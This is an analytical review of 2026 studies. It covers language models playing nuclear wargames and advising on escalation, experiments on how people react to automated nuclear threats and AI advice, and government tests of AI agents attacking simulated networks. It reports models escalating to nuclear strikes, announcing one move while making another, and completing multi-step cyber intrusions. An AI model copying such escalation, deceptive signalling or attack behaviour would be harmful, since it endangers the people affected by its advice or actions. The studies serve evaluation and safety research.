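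Three studies from 2026 tested newer models, and all of them included OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In one, it launched a nuclear strike almost every time, but in another it recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 0.01% of its answers about escalation. Much of the difference must therefore come from the tests themselves.

### Twenty-one games between AI leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more nuclear warheads (1,944 to 347) but fewer army divisions (16 to 140).

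On every turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do (the signal) and chose what it would actually do (the action), which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's signal and action only on the next turn.

The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne adapted from the escalation ladder of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their starting positions, 11 ranged from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war, and 10 were nuclear. The models saw a description of each action but not the number assigned to it. A full conventional assault counted as 80, a single tactical nuclear strike on a military target as 450, and an attack on the enemy's capital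 and cities as 1,000.

On each turn, the side whose action had the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points ended the game. If Avala chose the tactical strike (450) and Brenna chose the conventional assault (80), Avala would gain territory. Escalation also wore down both sides' forces, and if both chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, the result was mutual destruction. Otherwise, a player usually benefited from escalating further than its opponent.

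### What the models chose

In roughly 650 choices, no model made a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may have made surrender harder to learn than escalation, or that the models' reasoning treated every concession as ruinous to a country's reputation.

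The rules may be a more ordinary explanation for some of this behavior. A model that conceded lost territory to any opponent that did not also concede, and the models could see the territory change after each turn. Several scenarios also included warnings that backing down would lose them allies or encourage further challenges. The result is weak evidence of what a model would do if it could gain something by conceding, such as a ceasefire that both sides preferred to more fighting.

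Both sides made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The lowest step that counts as a signal is announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration", so signalling is much broader than nuclear use. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, and the two figures are easy to confuse. The figure for use counts every game in which at least one side reached 450 or higher, but two of the actions above 450 are only threats, one against the opponent's major cities and the other a final warning before a strategic strike. On three occasions a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so actual nuclear strikes may have occurred in slightly fewer than 20 games.

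The 95% figure counts games in which at least one side reached 450 or higher, so the rates for individual models are lower. Claude reached that level in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario that described an imminent first strike by the opponent.

The models also differed in how far their signals could be trusted. When Claude chose a low-level action, it matched its signal 84% of the time. When it chose an action in the range from a demonstration nuclear test to a tactical strike, it went beyond its signal 70% of the time. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall. Some of Gemini's reasoning described unpredictability as a deliberate tool, but the instructions had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so the model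 did not come up with the idea unaided.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would act with restraint and then did. Its opponents came to expect this and acted more aggressively. Payne concludes that credibility can invite aggression as well as deter it. This is consistent with deterrence theory, which holds that a threat must be believable to deter, because GPT-5.2's opponents expected it not to carry out a threat.

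Opponents moved to a lower level after 25% of the 268 actions at the level of nuclear signaling or above, and after 18% of those at 450 or higher on the ladder. Payne takes this as evidence that nuclear threats rarely deterred, but judging that requires knowing how often opponents stepped down when nobody had threatened them. The scoring also gave a threatened player a reason to match the threat, since falling behind on the ladder meant losing territory.

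### Deadlines and accidents

Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models were told about. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900. In a winner-takes-all contest for mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", chose a tactical nuclear strike and won.

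Twelve games is a small sample. If deadlines made no difference and GPT-5.2's six wins were spread randomly among its games, a split this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for its escalation. GPT-5.2 reached 450 or higher in all eight appearances with a deadline, but in only one of six without a deadline (counting its game against itself as two appearances).

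But the deadline may not have caused the change, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the side that hesitated would face total annihilation. In another, a defeated leader would face prison or execution, and "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of time and scenario, but he thinks time is the better explanation because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. A direct test would run the same story with and without the deadline.

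GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of an accident, depending on how the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. An accident raised the action by one to three steps on the ladder. Only the side that had the accident was told it was unintended.

In one game, GPT-5.2 chose the final warning, the last step before all-out war, so the smallest accident was enough to start one. In the other, it announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional assault. Gemini took the threat as a bluff and predicted conventional war on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the largest possible accident escalated them to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.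 Some footnotes in the paper record all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice, but the main text attributes it to accidents in both games.

The accident rule resembles Schelling's curved slope, on which the danger grows with each step down. Suppose the chance of an accident is 10% per turn. At the final warning, any accident means all-out war, so staying there for five turns carries a 41% risk. At the level of GPT-5.2's tactical strikes, only a three-step accident would lead to all-out war. If the three accident sizes are equally likely, the risk over five turns is about 16%. A model that never chooses all-out war can still run a substantial risk of it by spending several turns close to that level.

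Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training in which people rate a model's answers and the developer rewards the ones they prefer. He thinks this training set a high threshold for escalation without ruling it out, and still influenced GPT-5.2's choice of targets after it passed the threshold. He admits that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. Claude went no further than threatening cities, with or without a deadline, and never chose all-out war, so a model may also have a limit that a deadline does not change.

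### One decision at a time

Jensen and colleagues, from the Washington research institute CSIS and the data company Scale AI, asked AI models for single recommendations in scenarios with no opponent, score or winner. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed country had to decide how far to escalate. The other 75 covered three decisions, with 25 scenarios each: whether to join an arms control agreement, how strongly to act against another country's nuclear program, and whether to build nuclear weapons. Varying which real country had the leading role and adding some sentences turned these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

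In one escalation scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The order of the options changed at random so that a tendency to pick the first one, for example, would not distort the results. The rates below are averages across the escalation scenarios, and the last column gives the share of prompts for which all five answers matched.

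| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | All five answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 22% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9% | 0.7% | 36% |
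| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 15% | 0.9% | 37% |

Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, which Jensen and colleagues consider consistent with the nuclear taboo, the widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often. The researchers worry that advisory software that suggests such threats so readily could make them seem more normal.

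Models that were cautious about escalation were not necessarily cautious on other nuclear questions. Gemini was the model that most often recommended no escalation, but it advised against joining arms control agreements 69% of the time. Claude never recommended using nuclear weapons, yet it rejected arms control more often than five of the other seven models. All the models almost always advised countries without nuclear weapons not to build them.

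The answer options may have exaggerated the models' opposition to arms control, because a model could only accept or reject an agreement. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of prompts with "None of the above" as a choice, the models picked it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. The models picked it in only 12 of 64 answers about escalation.

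Changing which country the model advised had a larger effect than making the situation sound more desperate. Averaged across models, the combined rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31% when the model advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. GLM's rate was 55% for North Korea and 13% for the United States. In a separate comparison, the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that some officials favored a strategic nuclear strike. The rate rose clearly for only three models, and by 8 percentage points at most.

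Some of the variation may be sound advice, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a quarter of the answers for China in one small sample mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Other differences might come from how newspapers and books describe a country. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, and Jensen and colleagues avoid calling the differences a bias. The differences could still affect war planning. If American analysts had GLM play North Korea in an exercise, they might face a more threatening opponent than the real one and have no easy way to tell.

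### Asking the same question again

All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not in others. DeepSeek did this on 42% of prompts and Gemini on 13%. Shrivastava and colleagues found in 2024 that rewording a question about a military crisis, or just asking it again, changed models' decisions.

Language models choose their words partly at random, and the developer or user can adjust how much. Jensen and colleagues used a setting with considerable randomness. A less random setting would probably have made the models' answers more consistent, but it would not have made them sounder.

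Two models with the same average rate can therefore behave very differently. Suppose Avala's defense ministry tests a model and finds that it recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time. The model might recommend a threat every time in a fifth of the scenarios, perhaps the most desperate ones, and never in the rest. Officials could study those scenarios and decide whether they agreed. Or the model might have a 20% chance of recommending a threat in every scenario. An officer who wanted a nuclear threat among the president's options would then have a 67% chance of getting one by asking up to five times.

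If officials asked the second model five times and took the majority answer, that answer would be a nuclear threat about 6% of the time. This would make the advice steadier but hide how uncertain the model was. Taking the majority would not help if the model was consistently wrong. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. DeepSeek was more like the second model, as 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which at least one of its five answers was not nuclear.

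### Reasoning in Japanese

Language is another source of variation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision at the end of a fictional contest for resources. The model advised a country with nuclear weapons against an opponent that had none. A nuclear launch would win at once, and the opponent could not retaliate. The model's country was losing badly in one version, level with its opponent in another, and far ahead in a third, where it would win without a launch. Each model faced each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

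When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. When its country was already winning, it launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Language made little difference when its country was losing: the rate was 97% in English and 90% in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese when it was far ahead, but its rate rose from 53% in English to 100% in French and Portuguese. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language.

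A further test with Claude Sonnet, using the version in which its country was winning, varied the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately. Given an English prompt, it launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. A poor translation cannot explain the difference, since the question was identical. Given a Japanese prompt, it launched 80% of the time when reasoning in English and 7% when reasoning in Japanese.

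Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more strongly with their victims, and that a model reasoning in Japanese brings these associations into its answer. The Japanese answers did mention moral costs and civilian lives more often, though the prompt mentioned neither. In the English runs where its country was ahead, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 cases where it used moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. This pattern does not show that moral words caused the restraint, because a model may use them when it is already leaning toward restraint. Only one of the 8,646 answers in the study contained the Japanese name for Hiroshima.

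In the English runs, Claude Sonnet launched 40% of the time when it was ahead and had no instruction about how to reason. Telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised this to 93%. This may be the most worrying result, because an official might add such an instruction simply to get a more thorough answer. It also raises the question of whether Payne's games were affected by requiring the models to write several assessments before every move.

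### Why one model looks so different

GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of Touchent's runs, reached at least 450 in 64% of its games for Payne, and almost never recommended nuclear use to Jensen and colleagues. The most obvious explanation is that a strike could achieve different things in each test. Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to "WIN" and did not mention deaths or any other downside in the prompt. A launch guaranteed victory. A person playing the same board game might well launch too, so the high rate may show only that GPT-5.2 plays by the rules it is given. In Payne's games, a strike could gain territory, but the opponent could respond. Jensen and colleagues offered no reward for a strike.

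The studies also counted different things. Jensen and colleagues report the share of answers that recommended nuclear use, whereas Payne reports the share of games in which a model chose nuclear use at least once. His games averaged 16 turns, so the two sides together made 31 or 32 decisions in an average game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of all games would include one. A chance of about 9% per decision would produce the 95% that Payne reports.

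Decisions in real games are not independent, because one strike makes the next more likely. The arithmetic still shows that 95% and 2% are much closer than they look. It also suggests that an adviser that seems cautious on any single question might still recommend a nuclear strike at some point in a long crisis, when officials may consult it dozens of times.

The range of options also affected the results. Nuclear use was one of five options in Jensen and colleagues' test, so a model choosing at random would pick it 20% of the time. All eight models chose it far less often. In Touchent's runs, a launch was one of 11 levels, so a model choosing at random would launch in about 9% of runs. GPT-5.2 launched far more often than that. None of the three tests let the model suggest calling the rival leader or ask for more intelligence before deciding, as real advisers routinely do.

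Models may recommend nuclear use more readily when the countries are invented. A prompt about China or the United States brings in real policies and treaties, and probably associations with real cities, which "Alpha" and "Beta" lack. Jensen and colleagues found that replacing one real country with another had a large effect, so replacing a real country with an invented one could matter too, though none of these studies tested that directly.

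The studies mostly tested different versions of the models, except for GPT-5.2. Payne's study used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5, and Touchent's study mainly used Sonnet 4.6. Because the test also changed, the results do not show that Claude became more willing to launch between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 also ran under different conditions across the studies. Touchent, for instance, set it to low reasoning effort to save money and reduce variation.

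### Whether a game predicts advice

These experiments show that current methods can produce a model that recommends nuclear use in fluent strategic language, but they are weaker evidence of what a model would tell a government. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch. These models might also refuse in a real crisis. But a ministry that wanted answers could describe the problem as a planning exercise, or use a version of the model the developer had adapted for military work.

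Payne argues that his models' reasoning was somewhat connected to their choices. Claude, for example, wrote that threatening cities showed resolve without using strategic weapons, and it never went beyond such threats. Payne also describes cases in which the connection failed, such as when GPT-5.2, in games without a deadline, accurately explained that its position was getting worse and then did little about it. Officials therefore could not safely assume that a model's explanation predicted its next recommendation.

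None of the three studies from 2026 gave people the same test, so they can't show whether the models were more aggressive than humans would have been. Payne's rules might have led generals and diplomats to escalate too. The main comparison with experts is a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which put national security specialists and language models through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models in that study were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but Touchent quotes the study's own milder wording, that their responses "can be more aggressive". The scenario had no nuclear options, and the models are now several generations old.

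Jensen and colleagues left out a human baseline because experts disagree so much that a baseline would have required answers from a wide range of people. Measuring that disagreement would be useful, because a model that gives five different answers to a scenario looks less erratic if ten experienced officials split evenly over it than if all ten agree. The comparison would have to distinguish a single model contradicting itself from officials disagreeing with each other, since each official may be quite consistent.

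The results are also going out of date quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have replaced the models in Payne's tournament, and most of the models in the other two studies also have newer versions. The newer models may be more or less cautious. A developer that has read these papers could train its next model to avoid recommending nuclear use on similar questions. That would improve the model's score but might not change how it behaves in a long or unfamiliar crisis.

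### A more informative experiment

Researchers could learn more by changing one feature of a crisis at a time. They could write the same story with and without a deadline, with real or invented countries, and with scoring in which nuclear use either gains ground or leaves the user worse off. Combining these choices gives eight versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 75% in how often a model uses nuclear weapons, a study needs about 58 games on each side of the comparison. Playing each version 15 times, for 120 games in all, would put 60 on each side. Models could play that many quickly, and researchers could repeat the set whenever a company released a new model.

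Officials and officers would then have to play the same versions under the same rules. They could not play nearly as many games as the models, so the human figures would be less precise, but even a rough baseline would show whether the models' choices were unusual. Jensen and colleagues also recommend collecting experts' answers to their existing scenarios, which would be cheaper, and studying people and models working together. Games between models cannot show how officials respond to a model's advice.

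A government could test a model's advice more directly by adding the model to one of its own crisis exercises. The model would receive the same reports as the staff and could request more information or propose any action. Observers would record its recommendations without showing them to the players. Experienced officials would then judge the recommendations alongside the players' own, without knowing which came from the model. The test should use the complete system that the government plans to adopt, since Jensen and colleagues point out that instructions, documents and tools can all change how a model behaves.

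Payne thinks that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may be more willing to use nuclear weapons because they do not feel it. An exercise would also leave out that fear, because the officials taking part know that nobody will die, and they may be bolder as a result. A model that matched their choices could still be more aggressive than the same officials would be in a real crisis.

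## How people respond to AI advice and automated threats

Researchers have used surveys, short tasks and wargames to study how people react to AI advice and automated threats. Some studies test whether a nuclear threat works better when a machine would carry it out. Others measure how often people change their minds when software disagrees with them.

### A threat that a computer would carry out

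In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether British voters and politicians find a nuclear threat more believable when the launch is delegated to a machine. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

People read different versions of the warning. In the ambiguous version, Putin does not mention nuclear weapons. In the explicit version, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe, and he would make the final decision himself. In the automated version, Russian AI would launch the weapon if early-warning systems detected a NATO attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the automated version, that the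 system is on.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. In the first survey, everyone read the ambiguous threat and then either the explicit or the automated one. For the second, they removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin, because that wording might have inflated the effect. The third survey went to members of parliament, who each read all three versions.

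A threat counted as more credible if people thought Russia was more likely to use a nuclear weapon after NATO crossed Putin's line, and as more effective if they were less willing to support crossing that line. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit one. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if automation had no effect.

| Sample | Expected nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line | Expected accidental use |
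|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher (p < 0.001) | Lower (p < 0.05) | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant change | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | 0.6 points higher, not significant | About 9 points lower (p ≈ 0.02) | No significant change |

In the first survey, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing the line when a machine would respond, compared with 10.9% when Putin would. But between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz report that making the threat explicit rather than ambiguous raised the share of people who thought nuclear use more likely than not from 35% to 56%.

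### More effective among MPs but not more credible

On average, MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 34.3% after the ambiguous threat, 38.5% after the explicit one and 39.1% after the automated one. Automation made almost no difference to their estimates compared with the explicit threat. The strength of the result for the rise of about 4 points between the ambiguous and explicit threats implies a margin of error of roughly 4 or 5 points. An effect as large as the public's 12 points would therefore probably have shown up even in this small sample, although a small one might not have.

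Automation reduced MPs' support for crossing the line by about 9 percentage points, or ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. On the full seven-point scale, the shift was only 0.18 points (p ≈ 0.04). The experiment compared the two threats on three outcomes, so even if automation had affected none of them, there would be about a 12% chance of at least one result this strong, assuming the outcomes were independent. The effect was in the same direction in all three samples, which is some reassurance.

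Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. A politician who fears the worst case might then back down even if her best estimate has not changed. MPs might also have found backing down easier to justify to voters, because they could point to an unprecedented machine. The experiment did not test either explanation.

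In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a summary of their results for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) wrote that automation made threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Only the first survey clearly showed both effects.

The public's fear of accidents complicates the result further. A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if complying is safer than defying it. In the first survey, automation raised the public's estimate of the risk of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO attacked and about 13 points if it held back. By these estimates, holding back reduced the risk no more than it did under Putin's control. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident might still push a target to give in. That would make sense if people expected Putin to switch the system off once NATO gave way.

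### Backlash and bluffing

Threats can also harden public attitudes in the country being threatened. Compared with the ambiguous warning, the explicit and automated threats led the British public to see Russia as more dangerous, and made them more willing to raise defense spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation had no significant additional effect, although Schwartz and Horowitz had expected it to make this backlash worse. They think any nuclear threat may have made attitudes so hostile that automation could add little. MPs did not answer these questions.

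The timing favors the government making the threat, because any concession would come during the crisis, whereas a larger British defense budget would take years to produce more weapons. A leader who has already decided to make an explicit nuclear threat might therefore see little extra downside in saying that a machine would carry it out.

A leader might also be tempted to claim to have an automated launch system without building one. A bluff would carry no risk of accidental launch, and the leader could still change his mind. Schwartz and Horowitz note that such a claim can influence a rival who thinks it might be true, and that a government might deliberately stay vague. If the 12-point effect shrinks in proportion to belief, a claim that people thought 25% likely to be true would raise the expected chance of nuclear use by about 3 points.

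Rivals have reason to doubt a government that says it has delegated the decision to a machine, because they know bluffing is easy. The government would need to prove its claim, perhaps with a demonstration, and even proof that the machine was on would not show that the government could not turn it off. The experiments avoided this problem by having intelligence agencies confirm the threat. They therefore measured the effect of a believed threat, which is probably larger than the effect of an announcement alone.

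### Friend or enemy

Automation can influence both the rivals who face automated threats and the people who receive automated advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants looked at pictures of airplanes and decided whether each belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's.

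After five practice rounds with feedback, participants classified ten more airplanes with some features partly or fully hidden. They had 7 or 10 seconds to look at each one. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing. Whether the advice was right varied at random.

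Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to trust it most. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and found that people with the lowest scores switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for middle scores and fell to 16% for the highest. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in a technology, although the differences are modest.

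People also switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested. An extensively tested human persuaded them slightly more often than an extensively tested AI, but the AI was more persuasive when both were still in testing. People who were more confident in their own ability switched less often. Those who got every practice airplane right later switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% of those who got none right.

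Switching an answer after receiving advice does not necessarily show automation bias. The average person got 53% of the practice airplanes right, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often reasonable. Among people who had done poorly in practice, those who knew more about AI used its advice better. The accuracy of their switching rose from around 50% among those who knew the least about AI to nearly 70% among those who knew the most.

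### Cadets and civilians of the same age

Soldiers might behave differently from the public. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check every feature against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. When the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI, knowledge of AI and practice scores.

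The cadets scored 77% in practice, against 52% for the public. Skill could explain some of the gap in automation bias, but the adjusted figures account for practice scores. Cadets also knew more about AI and were more skeptical that it was more accurate than people, but neither knowledge nor attitudes predicted automation bias in the adjusted comparison. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training made the cadets harder to mislead, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets all attended an American academy, while the public came from nine countries and had answered earlier, in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use.

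Kahn and colleagues also conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning it more closely matched what an adviser deserved. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether it was a human or an AI, while the young public made almost no distinction. The cadets' reaction was sensible given what they knew, but the study's design made both kinds of adviser right about half the time. The result therefore shows that cadets responded to claims about testing, not that they would recognize a better adviser from its performance.

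Kahn and colleagues report that people rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's, and conclude that this "algorithm aversion" is far more common than accepting wrong advice. Both percentages are probably much too high. The analysis should cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but it seems to include rounds in which people already had the right answer, agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. It counts 516 rounds for the cadets. The 236 cadets played five easy rounds each and received AI advice in about 44% of them, which gives roughly 520 rounds with advice, whether or not the AI disagreed. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580 rounds, close to the 1,592 in the analysis.

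This problem affects the finding on automation bias less, because only people who started with the right answer could switch to a wrong one. Cadets probably started with the right answer more often, so wrong advice had more chances to mislead them. That makes their lower error rate more impressive.

### Fifteen officers against a ChatGPT Russia

In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) describes a November 2025 wargame in which the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia against fifteen NATO defense attachés and senior military representatives. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The game ran for five turns covering about a day. In its instructions, the institute told the model to weigh the interests of different Russian institutions and penalized moves that risked escalation.

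When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way. It also protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged video footage that made the boarding look like aggression. Some officers wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the public argument. They had a similar debate when the model invented a legal justification for the Russian presence. Some participants said the model's quick replies put them under constant pressure to reassess the risks.

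These reactions show that a language model can give experienced officers a hard problem, but not that the officers chose differently than they would have against a human opponent. The institute was testing the model's performance, not the officers', and had no comparison group facing a human team. The fifteen participants also made decisions together, so the results come from only one game.

The officers and outside Russia specialists found the model coherent but too restrained. It never made a nuclear threat or used the personal pressure between leaders that they associate with the Kremlin. The penalty for escalation probably encouraged this restraint. Wolfe also reports that participants struggled to work out the model's intentions, which made it harder to plan a response. Officers who trained mainly against such an opponent might come to expect too much caution from Russia.

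The model in this game acted as an adversary, so the results reveal little about how officers treat a model that advises them. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compares experts with models, but the two played separately, so the study does not show how experts respond to a model's advice either.

### From a survey to a cabinet room

Experiments like these isolate the effect of one change well. If two randomly chosen groups read the same story except for who launches the weapon, a large difference in their answers probably comes from that detail. The experiments are less useful for predicting how strongly a leader would react. Like players in a crisis exercise, the MPs had no real city at stake, and they had no intelligence officers to question or allies to call.

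Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 comparisons in which elites and the public responded in the same direction over 98% of the time, and by a similar amount almost 90% of the time. Nuclear threats may be an exception, because the MPs in their own study differed from the public on whether automation made nuclear use more likely. The public surveys may be more useful as evidence of the political pressure on a leader, because a prime minister has more freedom to back down if voters are frightened too.

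The airplane task is closer to an air defense crew's work than to a president's. Like the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries, participants had to classify an aircraft quickly. Each picture had a right answer, and in the easier rounds a careful person could find it without help. A president deciding whether a rival is bluffing has no guide to compare with the evidence. She may never find out whether the advice she rejected was right, which makes it hard to learn when to trust such advice.

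### Advice that comes with reasons

The AI in the airplane task only labeled planes as friendly or hostile. A language model can also explain its answer, reply to objections and recommend what to do next. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) says that the US government already uses such models to plan scenarios and suggest courses of action.

Giving reasons can make bad AI advice easier to catch. Suppose a model recommends that Avala's president raise the nuclear alert, partly because Brenna has recalled its ambassador. An adviser who knows that the ambassador went home for a funeral can reject that part of the case. He couldn't have spotted the mistake if the screen had shown only "attack likely".

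A fluent argument can make its conclusion seem more certain than it is. If the model's case depends on five independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, there is only a 59% chance that all five are. The president may remember the persuasive story but forget the doubt about each claim. The model might also move the discussion to how Avala should respond before anyone has settled whether Brenna is preparing to attack.

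An explanation may not give officials enough to judge the advice. In the Arctic game, Wolfe found that the model's stated reasons tended to describe what a move achieved, with little about the alternatives or why the model had rejected them. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that make users check the output independently seem to work better.

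Researchers could test this in a simulated crisis by randomly assigning officers to three groups and giving them all the same intelligence reports. The first group would work without AI, the second would receive only a model's conclusion, and the third would receive the model's full argument and could question it. The advice would have to be right in some cases and wrong in others, because if it were always wrong, an officer who rejected all of it could appear to judge it well.

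## What tests show about AI in cyber operations

An officer can reject AI advice before anyone acts on it, but in a cyber operation an AI agent may carry out the attack itself, faster than anyone could check each step. If Avala could break into the network that carries Brenna's launch orders, Brenna's leaders might doubt that they could retaliate. Avala could also use cyberattacks to shut down Brenna's ports without missiles, or to sabotage Brenna's AI program. Whether agents could do these things depends partly on their skill, which researchers can test on simulated networks.

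### From single challenges to whole networks

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag challenge. Testers hide a piece of data, the flag, in a computer system with a weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts these challenges into four levels of difficulty. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded at them 73% of the time.

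In a real attack, many steps must succeed in a row. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent starts with a foothold and works toward a final goal. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

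A small increase in an agent's success rate at each step can greatly increase how often it completes all 32 steps of the range. If each step worked 96.3% of the time, independently of the others, an agent would complete the range in 30% of attempts. At 98.4% per step, it would complete the range in 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty and an agent can often retry one, but this calculation helps explain why the number of completed attacks can jump suddenly when models improve only a little.

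Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on Cooling Tower, where it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

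Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. If two models each had a 45% chance of success per attempt, their success counts would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. But even one success shows that a model can complete the whole attack.

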